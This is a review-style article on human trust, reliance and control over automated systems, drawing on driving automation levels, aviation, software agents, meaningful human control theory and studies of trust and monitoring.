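# Human control, user trust and recovery in automated systems

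## Trust, reliance and acceptance when a machine does the work

Automation is the independent performance, by a device or system, of a function that a person used to carry out. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the human factors design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives almost the same definition, which covers a thermostat as well as an autopilot. The definition doesn't specify what the person does afterwards, but in most workplaces they stay and take up a different job, setting the machine's goal, watching it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control, and the person who does it the operator. The people who benefit or get hurt may not be operators themselves, such as the passengers on an airliner operated by its captain.

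Supervising a machine is a different skill from doing the work by hand. Someone who steers a vehicle gets constant evidence of how it is behaving, while a supervisor has to decide whether to leave the machine alone based on displays and occasional results. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See credit the engineer Thomas Sheridan with proposing in 1975 that trust may govern this decision much as it governs dealings between people. Many laboratory and field studies have since investigated the idea.

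### Levels of automation

Engineers describe degrees of supervision with scales called levels of automation. The best-known scale is for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International that is usually called J3016, sorts driving features into six levels according to who does which part of the driving. The parts are controlling steering and speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, and the "fallback", which is whatever someone must do when the system fails or reaches its limits. The levels don't cover choosing the destination. Each feature also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its manufacturer designed it.

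| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
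| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 3, the system takes over the duty to watch the road, but a person must still respond when the car issues a request to intervene. At Level 4, the system also takes over the fallback, so the car must reach what the standard terms a minimal risk condition without anyone's help, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, switching on the hazard lamps and summoning roadside assistance. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, tells car buyers "You drive, you monitor" for features up to Level 2; from Level 4 upwards, the system drives and "you ride". NHTSA describes Level 3 features as not widely available for Americans to buy, and Level 4 features as not available to them at all. The public mostly encounters Level 4 as paying passengers in robotaxis such as Waymo's, the starting example in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...* (Božović,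 2026).

The scale also specifies how quickly the system disengages when the user asks. At Levels 1 to 3 it does so immediately. At Levels 4 and 5 it may delay and, where appropriate, disengage only once the car has reached a minimal risk condition or a driver is driving. The delay makes sense because a Level 4 car may carry nobody who is fit or in a position to drive.

People often read too much into SAE International's automation levels. Manufacturers assign a level based on what they designed a feature to do, and no test can measure it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat still has the role of the person ready to take over, and a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver. The levels also don't rank quality. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport courses have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that copes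 with mixed traffic in bad weather is much harder to engineer. The levels apply to features, not cars, so one vehicle can switch between Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 traffic jam feature and Level 4 valet parking.

The standard avoids using the word "control" loosely because it has too many technical, legal and popular meanings. Telling drivers that they do "not have control" can also suggest that no human authority remains, even though they may still choose the route and switch the feature off.

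### A car, an airliner and a software agent

A car with a Level 3 motorway feature drives itself part of the time. In a traffic jam, the driver is allowed to look away from the road. When the traffic clears, the car is no longer in the conditions its maker designed the feature for, and the driver has to take the wheel again. The supervisor is an ordinary motorist with no special training, who may well be watching a film.

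Airline pilots are professionals who supervise automated flight controls. On many modern airliners, the pilot's stick or yoke sends signals to computers, which move the elevators and ailerons to pitch and roll the aircraft. No cable or rod connects the pilot's controls to these surfaces. On some types, the computers also keep bank and speed within limits regardless of the pilot's input. An autopilot can also fly a heading, an altitude or a whole route that the crew has entered. The crew trains for failures and follows written procedures, but the number of modes and computers makes it hard for anyone to fully predict what the automation will do next.

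The newest of these systems is a software agent that can send mail and change files. A user gives it a written instruction, such as to clear a backlog of invoices, and the agent reads messages, sends replies and edits documents until the job is finished. It can act faster than the user can read, and the user has no equivalent of a driver's view of the road or a pilot's view of the horizon to show that something is going wrong. Some errors are also harder to repair than others. The user can restore a changed file from a backup but can't reliably recall a message that a customer has opened.

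### What trust is, and what it is not

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system for something that matters when the system could fail. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that trust, given how it performs and how its makers and owners build and run it. Reliance is letting the system act or following its output, whatever the person feels about it.

The emphasis on willingness comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", which means having something to lose. The one who trusts expects the other to do something important to them, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Under this definition, a person can trust someone they cannot check or compel. Researchers disagree about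 whether the definition also implies that control leaves no room for trust.

The definition needs adjusting before it fits a machine. Mayer and colleagues meant it for trust in another identifiable party whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. Few drivers think of lane-keeping software that way, though an agent that writes polite emails is a less clear case. Lee and See let the "agent" be either a person or a piece of automation. They also define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. An attitude comes one step before a willingness to act, but both definitions keep trust separate from the behaviour that may follow it, which is the point that matters most for automation.

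Distinguishing trust from reliance is useful because people can rely on a system without trusting it. A passenger who has missed the last bus may ride home in a driverless taxi because nothing else is running, relying on the car completely but hardly trusting it. Mayer and colleagues describe the same pattern between people at work, where a lack of alternatives, or a powerful manager who would punish any betrayal, can produce cooperation that looks like trust. People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See point to operators who trust their automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A company that counts how often people use its system has therefore measured reliance, and should be cautious about reporting the figure as trust.

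Predictability is also different from trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees know this will happen, so they keep bad news to themselves. An agent that deletes every attachment over a certain size is just as predictable, but no one would trust it with the company's contracts.

Acceptance means that people adopt or tolerate a system, whereas acceptability concerns whether those who use it or bear its risks ought to accept it. Suppose a driver-assistance feature steers smoothly and earns excellent ratings from owners, but often fails to detect cyclists at dusk. The owners accept it. The cyclists bear much of the risk without having been consulted, and they have a strong case that the feature should not be on sale. Owner ratings could not refute that case, because it depends on how large the danger is and who has to live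 with it.

People may also reject automation that works well. Lee and See cite Shoshana Zuboff's research, published in 1988, on workplaces that were introducing computers. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit. Zuboff also found that operators who had already worked with computer systems were more willing to trust and accept the automation, so the rejection probably had to do with the workforce's habits as well as the equipment.

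### Trust as a guide to reliance

Lee and See's central claim is that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex to understand completely and the situation demands more than a procedure can supply. They borrow a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. For example, a driver's belief that the car has handled this motorway well for months supports an attitude of trust. That trust supports an intention to let the car drive, and the driver then relies on the car if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in their own skill can each change the outcome, so trust influences reliance but does not determine it.

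On this account, the designer's goal is calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and undertrust falls short of them. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", a word that can also suggest active suspicion. These errors in trust tend to produce errors in reliance, which Parasuraman and Riley had named in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can appear as a failure to monitor it or as biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped.

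Lee and See cite two accidents as examples of overtrust. The pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as the autopilot flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Both are plain cases of misuse, but they are weaker evidence about trust, because no one measured the crews' trust beforehand and a crew may fail to step in because of distraction or confusion as well as overtrust.

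Calibration alone is also a coarse measure. A person's trust may be about right on average but change too little when the system's abilities change a lot, which Lee and See call poor resolution. A person may also trust the system for the wrong function or at the wrong time. A motorist can reasonably trust a car to hold its lane but not to notice a stopped lorry, or trust it in sunshine but not once snow begins to fall. Lee and See call this discrimination between functions and between moments specificity, and a single rating of "trust in the car" misses nearly all of it.

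Lee and See group the possible grounds for calibrated trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within their intent. Someone who has watched a mail agent file a thousand invoices correctly has evidence of performance. But that record is weak evidence of what the agent will do with an invoice that contains an instruction to pay a different account. To predict that, the user needs some understanding of the agent's process. Research on trust between people suggests that trust with several grounds survives a disappointment better than trust with only one. Lee and See think this may explain why trust in automation looks resilient in some studies and fragile in others.

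Laboratory experiments have mostly found that a system's performance is the strongest influence on trust, but research in real control rooms complicates this result. Among experienced British rail signallers working with an automatic route-setting system, those who intervened least reported understanding it better than those who intervened most, though both groups rated its competence about equally. The sample was small, and the groups also differed on one question about reliability, so the finding suggests that understanding supports trust alongside reliability.

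A trusting disposition is a poor predictor of misuse. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected more of its failures than low scorers did (53.4% against 18.7%) when its reliability stayed constant. They suggest as one possibility that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

Disuse often has causes unrelated to the operator's temperament. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, and in particular to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose that an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds wrongly on only 1% of the checks where nothing is amiss, and that one check in a thousand involves a fault. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults and 99 correct alarms, but also 999 false ones. About ten alarms in every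 eleven are false, so the alarm does not deserve much trust in this setting despite its high accuracy. Operators who begin to ignore it are responding sensibly, but they will also miss most of the 99 real faults it detects.

Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's role then consists of the tasks left over. This can encourage both misuse and disuse, and the operator may have a duty to intervene without the information or practice needed to do so.

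## What human control consists of

To control a machine, an operator has to find out what it is doing and be able to do something about it. In *Tuning the Agent Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2002) define control by these two parts, feedback and intervention, as part of an argument about how control relates to trust. Feedback means checking whether the other party has done the task and whether the result is the one intended. Intervention means responding to a deviation or a surprise.

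Control requires both parts. A user who can read an invoice agent's log but cannot pause the agent can only watch it make mistakes. Without the log, a user who can pause the agent has to guess when to do so. The information must also arrive in time to act on. A weekly list of payments may show that the agent repeats certain errors, but it comes too late to stop a payment made earlier that week.

### Five ways to intervene

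Falcone and Castelfranchi analyse interventions that stop, substitute, correct, specify or repair a delegated task. Suppose a user tells a software agent to clear 200 supplier invoices by checking each one against an order, paying it and writing to the supplier.

Stopping ends the delegation. For example, a user who notices duplicate payments may press the stop button. If the agent has paid a supplier but not yet recorded the payment, whoever resumes the work may pay again. In substitution, the user does some or all of the task, for example by answering one angry supplier personally while the agent handles the rest. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) treats both as design problems. Someone has to decide in advance whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish its current step, and how to roll back safely after a person takes over.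 Whether the agent should abort at once depends on the step. It should probably finish recording a payment it has already made, but immediately abandon a mailing to the wrong customers.

Correction changes the agent's task, for example by having it prepare payments but no longer send them. Specification keeps the task the same but limits how the agent may carry it out, for example by restricting it to invoices under £500 and bank accounts already on file.

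Repair means supplying something the goal requires without changing the agent's task. If twelve invoices lack order numbers, the user can get the numbers from the purchasing department, and the agent can continue as before. Repair in this sense is different from undoing harm, such as recovering money sent to the wrong account, which is a new job and may fail.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) grades interventions by mental effort, which includes anticipating their effects and watching for them. A user needs only a suspicion that something is wrong to stop a system. A driver who takes over until the car has passed a construction site needs little effort because they can rely on routine. Rewriting an agent's payment rules takes more effort because the user must work out how the new rules will affect invoices that nobody has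 looked at yet.

Stopping is also the intervention most likely to fail when an agent works quickly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on agents that take irreversible actions or operate faster than people can follow. A £500 spending limit that the user sets before the run still applies at any speed, provided the payment software enforces it.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

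Authority is permission to act, ability is having the skill, time and tools to do so, and responsibility is having to answer for the result. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) adopts a rule from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues that a person's ability should be at least as great as their authority, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility. A car limits its driver's ability if it has no steering wheel or sounds its alarm only at the last second.

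A person's approval means little when they have more authority over a decision than ability to make it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe software that scores job candidates from their facial expressions, words and tone of voice in a video interview, with no explanation of the scores given to the employer. A manager who has the final say over hiring but only signs off the software's list is not assessing the candidates.

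When responsibility exceeds authority, the person becomes a scapegoat. A clerk might have to answer for every payment the invoice agent makes, while another department sets the agent's spending limit and refuses to lower it. If a fraudulent invoice just under the limit goes through, the clerk takes the blame for a limit they had no power to change.

The ordering rule allows ability to exceed authority, which is often sensible. An off-duty pilot travelling as a passenger should not be allowed to take over the aircraft. But in an emergency, the rule can delay a response. A colleague who sees the invoice agent paying a fraudster, and knows how to stop it, may have to spend twenty minutes finding someone with permission.

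### Nominal, effective and felt control

Nominal control is a formal provision for intervening, such as a button, a right or a duty, whether or not it works. Control is effective if using it would change the outcome. Felt control is the person's sense of being in control, which can be too strong or too weak. If a stop button closes the agent's window while the job keeps running on a server, the user has nominal control and probably feels in control, but has no effective control. A nervous beginner may feel helpless even though the agent waits for approval before every payment.

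In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), John McDermid says an effective override requires enough time, the right knowledge and the skill to carry it out. The knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system. A judge who receives a computer's sentencing recommendation can compare it with case law. Someone who knows only what the system has reported may end up "simply clicking 'OK'". An approval screen for the invoice agent could show the original invoice beside the order, or only the agent's summary that the two match. Both designs would have the same button, but the user could catch a misreading only with the first.

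A capable supervisor may still be unable to intervene, so *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates a supervisor's capability, which includes authority, skill, willingness and awareness of the situation, from the feasibility of an intervention. For example, a user who spots a mistake one second after the agent sends an email may be fully capable and still unable to recall the message. Effective control can therefore shrink during a task, since the same user could have corrected the email while it was a draft.

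It also matters who has control, because an operator may have effective control while other people have little or none. A robotaxi passenger chooses the destination and may ask the car to stop, but does not steer. A cyclist in the next lane does not choose whether to be involved. The job candidates in the hiring example never see their scores.

People in this position can sometimes challenge a decision afterwards. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews a design approach called contestable AI, in which people affected by a decision can ask for a review by a human who has the power to change it. That would help a rejected candidate or a supplier whose invoice the agent refused, but it would do little for a cyclist about to be hit.

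### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted more than a person's presence in the process. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but lacks the information and options needed to make a decision. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the idea a philosophical basis by adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. In that account, people control an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper derives from it two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

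Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or facts were different. Good results alone don't prove that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave correct answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. An invoice agent that approves anything with a familiar logo would likewise perform well until a fraudster copied the logo.

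Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who is in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. These two kinds of understanding can easily be split between people. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders may accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the result a responsibility gap.

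These conditions don't require an operator at the controls. A system can meet the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of designers or lawmakers, and changing its surroundings can help as much as changing its software. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if the road authority gives it a separate lane. The conditions also don't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, which is why the commander is culpable.

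The theory leaves open whose reasons count in a given case, and people can disagree about that on moral grounds. Its wording is also disputed. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) set out to resolve an ambiguity in the existing formulations so that designers could apply them. The larger difficulty for anyone who wants to steer or stop a machine is that meaningful human control is mainly a theory of responsibility. A robotaxi could respond properly to traffic law, and its manufacturer could accept full responsibility for it, even if the passenger had no way to make it pull over.

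### Calvert's framework

Engineers need something more concrete than tracking and tracing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues translated these conditions into four properties: an explicit domain that covers both what the system can do and what it ought to do, compatible representations of the situation in the person and the machine, people with enough ability and authority to meet their responsibilities, and clear links from the machine's actions to people who know they are responsible. Calvert goes further and maps everyone who can influence a system. The map draws on research into weapons, automated driving and healthcare, and on related ideas such as certification.

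Calvert orders these people by their distance from the operation. The technology and its user are at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. Around them are the designers, the people who train users, and the immediate surroundings. Governments, regulators and society are the most distant, or "distal". Control can improve from close by, as when a user learns which suppliers' invoices confuse the agent, or from further away, when the vendor updates the software or a regulator changes a rule.

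To apply the framework, the designer identifies the parts of the system and the people connected with them, then examines who can operate it directly and who can influence it from further away. For tracing, the designer follows the chain of control and checks whether each person in it has the necessary knowledge and ability, and whether there is a backup. For tracking, the designer asks how the system's behaviour will stay in line with human intentions. In Calvert's example of diagnostic software, a hospital would decide whether physicians, the hospital itself or the supplier holds ultimate responsibility, require a physician to approve each diagnosis before treatment, and have the software alert clinicians when its confidence is low.

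The framework is a useful checklist for finding people who have duties without power, but Calvert built it from the literature and did not try it on a working system. Calvert also concedes that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because someone has to define the relevant reasons for each system. Calvert expects users to get better at exerting control as they gain experience. This looks too hopeful, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that drivers who seldom drive may lose their skill.

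### Whether automation and control trade off

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978 that runs from full human control to full computer autonomy. On this scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this misleads designers and proposes separate axes for automation and human control. A phone camera scores high on both. It sets focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture, previews the result and can touch the screen to move the focus.

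Shneiderman doesn't want every device to have high levels of both automation and human control. Airbags and pacemakers have to act too fast for human control, and people usually want to play the piano themselves. Designers can also provide too much automation or too much human control. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automatic flight-control function out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

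Shneiderman argues that SAE International's levels of driving automation reflect the same one-dimensional thinking. This criticism is only partly fair. Tasks do pass to the system one after another as the levels rise, but the levels leave out some human choices, such as the destination.

Shneiderman works through a harder test of the two-axis view, using four versions of a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain relief. The first is a plain drip that delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. The second is more automated and chooses doses from sensor readings, but no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. The third gives the patient a trigger, with a lockout of typically six to ten minutes between doses and a cap on the total over one to four hours. The fourth keeps the trigger and adds software that fits the dose to the patient and the disease,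 explains the limits, and reports to a hospital control centre.

The fourth pump has more automation than the third and still leaves the patient the trigger, so more automation does not always mean less control. But if the patient presses the trigger again two minutes after a dose, the pump's limit blocks the second dose, whatever the patient wants. High control and high automation can coexist when the person and the machine make different decisions, or when the person can correct the machine's choice before it takes effect. When their choices conflict over the same action at the same moment, only one can take effect. Shneiderman also gives no way to measure either axis and lists objective measures as future work, so placing a device on the chart requires judgement.

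### Felt control in a driving simulator

A driver and a computer can both turn a steering wheel at the same time. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of arranging this with 24 drivers in a simulator. In shared control, the driver and the automation applied force to the wheel together, so the driver could feel and continuously correct what the automation was doing. In traded control, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take full control, and it returned gradually after the driver let go for more than a second.

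The participants repeatedly overtook slower vehicles on a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, with no working pedals. After one manual drive, each completed four drives in each automated mode, in random order. Every automated drive included a silent failure, in which the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would hit them unless the driver intervened. After each drive, the participants rated statements from 1 to 10, including that they had enough control, that the car understood their intentions and that they trusted it.

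Drivers responded better to the failures under shared control than under traded control. They reacted sooner, by about 1.3 standard deviations, used less peak force and kept a larger margin before a collision. Some of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, since George and colleagues used a different signal in each mode to detect the driver's response. Ratings of control and trust were also higher under shared control, but this comparison was exploratory, so the researchers had not predicted the result.

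Drivers' sense of control was a poor guide to how promptly they would act. George and colleagues had predicted that drivers who reacted faster would feel more in control. Instead, after allowing for the control mode and the other measures of driving, they found that slower reactions went with higher ratings of sufficient control (a slope of 0.24, p = 0.014). They suggest that a late correction has to be larger, and that a large movement of the wheel may feel more like being in charge. Complacency could also explain the result, but it fits poorly with the comparison between modes, where shared control had both the faster reactions and the higher ratings.

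The result is fragile, however, because it was one of fifteen predicted links between ratings and behaviour, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value of about 0.003. Only one of the fifteen predictions held. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (p = 0.001). In both modes the car followed a pre-recorded path that never adapted to the driver, so a well-tuned steering wheel alone can apparently make drivers feel understood.

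The evidence on trust is even more limited. Drivers reported more trust but less control on drives where the car strayed further from the automation's planned path. Both findings were exploratory, and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. It also did not directly test whether drivers who felt more in control trusted the car more.

All 24 participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at one Dutch university, and many had little experience of automated cars. George and colleagues present the findings as preliminary evidence for their method rather than as general facts about drivers. They measured each feeling with a single question, and the participants drove in a simulator, where they could not be hurt. The participants also knew from the instructions that the automation might cause collisions, and it then failed on every automated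 drive. This gave them a reason to stay alert that someone whose car had driven faultlessly for months would not have.

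## Whether control replaces trust or builds it

Drivers in George and colleagues' simulator rated both control and trust higher when they shared the steering wheel with the automation. Designers who offer control to win trust hope for this result, but it fits badly with a common view in philosophy that control replaces trust. Suppose a driver has used a car's motorway assistance on every commute for years, always keeping both hands near the wheel but never having to intervene. Researchers would disagree about whether this driver trusts the car.

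### Monitoring as the opposite of trust

The argument against calling this trust is that trust requires vulnerability, and monitoring someone while standing ready to step in reduces that vulnerability. People usually monitor for that reason. On this view, a person who monitors more trusts less, and one who monitors closely enough does not trust at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives a more cautious version, in which monitoring and constraint reduce trust only "after a certain threshold perhaps".

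Other versions have no threshold. According to the review *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers, unlike psychologists, consider being unable to monitor the other party essential to trust. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models populations whose members can spend time and effort checking on each other. It equates trust with how common strategies that reduce this checking are, which lets researchers measure trust without asking people how they feel.

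A driver who always keeps their hands near the wheel may still trust the car. Hands near the wheel make the driver less vulnerable only if the driver could react in time. If the car can swerve faster than anyone can correct it, the driver is as exposed as a passenger. The driver may also keep their hands there because of the law, an alarm or habit. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor, so a driver can trust the car and still watch it. A better test than hand position is whether the driver would gladly ride in the back seat, with no way to take over. A driver who would take the train instead probably doesn't trust the car to drive alone.

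Data from people using AI also fit poorly with a strict opposition. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose in 392 trials whether to reject an AI system's help, verify its work or delegate fully. They tended to delegate more when they reported higher trust (a rank correlation of 0.522), as a strict opposition would imply. But they kept control in 172 of the 217 trials with high trust ratings (79.3%). That figure includes trials in which they rejected the help, so it overstates how often people trusted a system while checking it. A defender of the strict view could also reply that the ratings showed that participants thought well of the system, not that they were willing to depend on it.

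Some philosophers would have an unrelated reason to deny that the driver trusts the car. Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas someone who only relies on a thing, such as an alarm clock that breaks, can only be disappointed. On her view, nobody trusts a car, whether or not their hands are near the wheel. Lee and See's definition of trust avoids this problem because it covers machines.

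### Two sources of confidence

In research on organisations, Das and Teng's *Between trust and control* (1998) argues that a firm's confidence that a partner will cooperate comes from two distinct sources, trust and control. A driver's confidence in arriving safely could likewise rest partly on trust in the car and partly on being ready to take the wheel.

Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema, in *Trust and Control Interrelations*, describe two accounts of how trust and control interact. On the substitution view, both make other people's behaviour more predictable, but control takes time and money. A firm can therefore save by controlling less when it trusts its partner, but has to control more when it distrusts them. In a 2003 study of work teams, for example, Costa found that members who trusted each other cooperated more and monitored each other less.

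On the complementarity view, rules and clear measures give people a track record by which to judge each other, and trust can grow from it. Trust in turn makes controls work better, because people resist them less. *Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations* (Lumineau, Long and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Magnum Photos, a cooperative owned by its photographers. Magnum screens new members for shared values, defines copyright clearly and limits members' autonomy, and these controls help photographers trust each other not to misuse their pictures.

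The evidence from firms looks contradictory. Cao and Lumineau (2015), in *Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance*, combined 149 studies of 33,051 relationships between organisations. Heavier use of contracts went with more trust, and the two together went with better performance and less opportunism. *Do formal contracts and relational governance function as substitutes or complements?* reports a similar pattern in information services, where managers paired more customised contracts with closer relationships. But Rai, Keil and colleagues (2012), in *Hybrid Relational-Contractual Governance for Business Process Outsourcing*, found that trust substituted for contractual control in producing client satisfaction in 335 outsourcing ventures.

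These findings are compatible because they concern different relationships. Firms may put more trust and more contract work into their most important partnerships, so both rise together. An extra clause may still add little to satisfaction where trust is already high. The positive correlation also doesn't show whether contracts create trust. Lumineau and colleagues want researchers to move beyond choosing between substitution and complementarity and study how the mix changes over time. Some scholars hold that trust and control continually define and create each other, but no one has yet made that idea measurable.

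In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used the general-purpose software agent OpenClaw for five tasks. Their trust was lowest for drafting an email, averaging 3.10, and their wish to approve the agent's work was highest, averaging 4.65. For advisory and low-stakes tasks, trust averaged 3.85 to 3.95 and the wish to approve averaged 2.50 to 2.85. This pattern looks like control substituting for trust, but the stakes could also explain it. A bad email can do more damage than a bad suggestion, so people might want a veto over the email even if they trusted the agent equally with both tasks.

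The driver's behavior doesn't fit either view well. If trust replaces control, the driver's hands should have moved away from the wheel as the car's good record grew. If control builds trust, the driver should trust the car by now, but their hands are still where they were in the first week. This may be because keeping them near the wheel takes so little effort that even a driver who trusts the car completely would gain almost nothing by moving them.

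Some of the organisational research also depends on the controlled party being a person. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) ran a game in which one player could set a minimum performance for another, who then chose how much to do. Most players in the second role did less when the first imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly saw it as a sign of distrust. Replications have given mixed results. Software such as a lane-keeping system does not resent being controlled, so control does not have this drawback with a machine. It also does not give a machine the incentive to behave well that it gives a person.

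### Trust in the agent and trust in the outcome

In *Trust and control*, Falcone and Castelfranchi avoid much of this difficulty by distinguishing strict trust, which is trust in an agent's own willingness and competence, from the global trust that a person needs before relying on the agent's action. Control opposes strict trust, because a person who relies on control isn't relying on the agent alone. But control also completes global trust by making up for a lack of strict trust. A manager who would never let an invoice agent pay suppliers by itself may be happy for it to prepare payments for approval, because the manager expects a better outcome with that check, even without thinking any better of the agent.

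Control can also raise or lower strict trust by changing how reliable the agent is. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish control that influences the agent to prevent mistakes or violations from control that corrects the result afterwards to prevent damage. An employee may work more carefully, or less willingly, when a supervisor is watching. With a machine, the influence has to be mechanical or informational. An invoice agent may become more reliable if a user's corrections teach it which suppliers need extra checks, or less reliable if repeated interruptions leave it with half-finished records.

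A person who relies on control still has to trust the mechanism and whoever operates it, and has to trust that the agent will accept being controlled. The manager, for example, has to trust that the approval screen shows the real payment, that no money leaves the bank before the click, and that the person clicking will notice an error. Users who supervise a system themselves also have to trust their own ability to do it.

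This account fits the driver's case best. The driver has global trust, since they drive with the assistance on every day. The driver's level of strict trust is unknown, and only taking away the control would reveal it. The years without an intervention are evidence that the car is reliable, provided that the driver made no small corrections and would have noticed a failure. If the car failed on 0.3% of trips, the chance of 1,000 trips without a failure would be only about 5%. But those years provide no evidence about the driver's ability to take over, because the driver has never tried.

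A record of good behaviour under control can also mislead. In the first of four studies in *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018), 182 people played an investment game in pairs over many rounds. One player could send points to a partner, the points quadrupled on the way, and the partner decided how many to return. In monitored rounds, the sender saw at once what the partner had returned. In other rounds, the sender found out only at the end of the experiment. Partners who knew in advance which rounds were monitored returned points in those rounds and exploited the sender in the others. Senders mistook the good behaviour they saw for trustworthiness and went on sending points in unmonitored rounds.

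Earlier experiments found the opposite error, in which people learn too little from good behaviour under control. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a 1958 study by Strickland, in which participants playing supervisors trusted a closely monitored subordinate less than another whose work was just as good. In 2002, Malhotra and Murnighan found that people credited good behaviour to a contract rather than to the person who had signed it. The supervised record of driving software can overstate its ability, even though ordinary driving software does not deliberately perform better when someone is watching. If the driver nudges the wheel slightly on every sharp bend, the car's success on bends is partly due to the driver.

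### What prospective bus passengers wanted

People unfamiliar with these theories often talk as if control simply increases trust. *I'm curious, I'm open to it, I test it, I trust it!* (Zoellick, Kluy and colleagues, 2021) reports on four focus groups with 21 employees and students of a university hospital in Berlin that was about to introduce four small automated buses on its campuses. None of the participants had ridden in the buses yet. The researchers asked how much they trusted the buses and what would increase or reduce that trust.

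Several participants wanted some form of control. One was relieved to learn that passengers could press a stop button, and expected to look for it first when boarding. Another wanted a person on board who could act in an emergency, and said "Thank God!" on hearing that an operator would ride along during the trial. Others wanted information, such as a windscreen display showing the bus's intended path and the obstacles it had detected. Zoellick and colleagues interpret this as a wish for control too.

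Participants expected more control to increase their trust. Zoellick and colleagues see this as conflicting with theory, because if trust requires uncertainty and vulnerability, more control should leave less room for it. They suggest that the participants were using "trust" to mean a feeling of comfort. In one exchange that supports this reading, the participant who welcomed the stop button said that it "comforts me a lot", but would have tried the bus without it.

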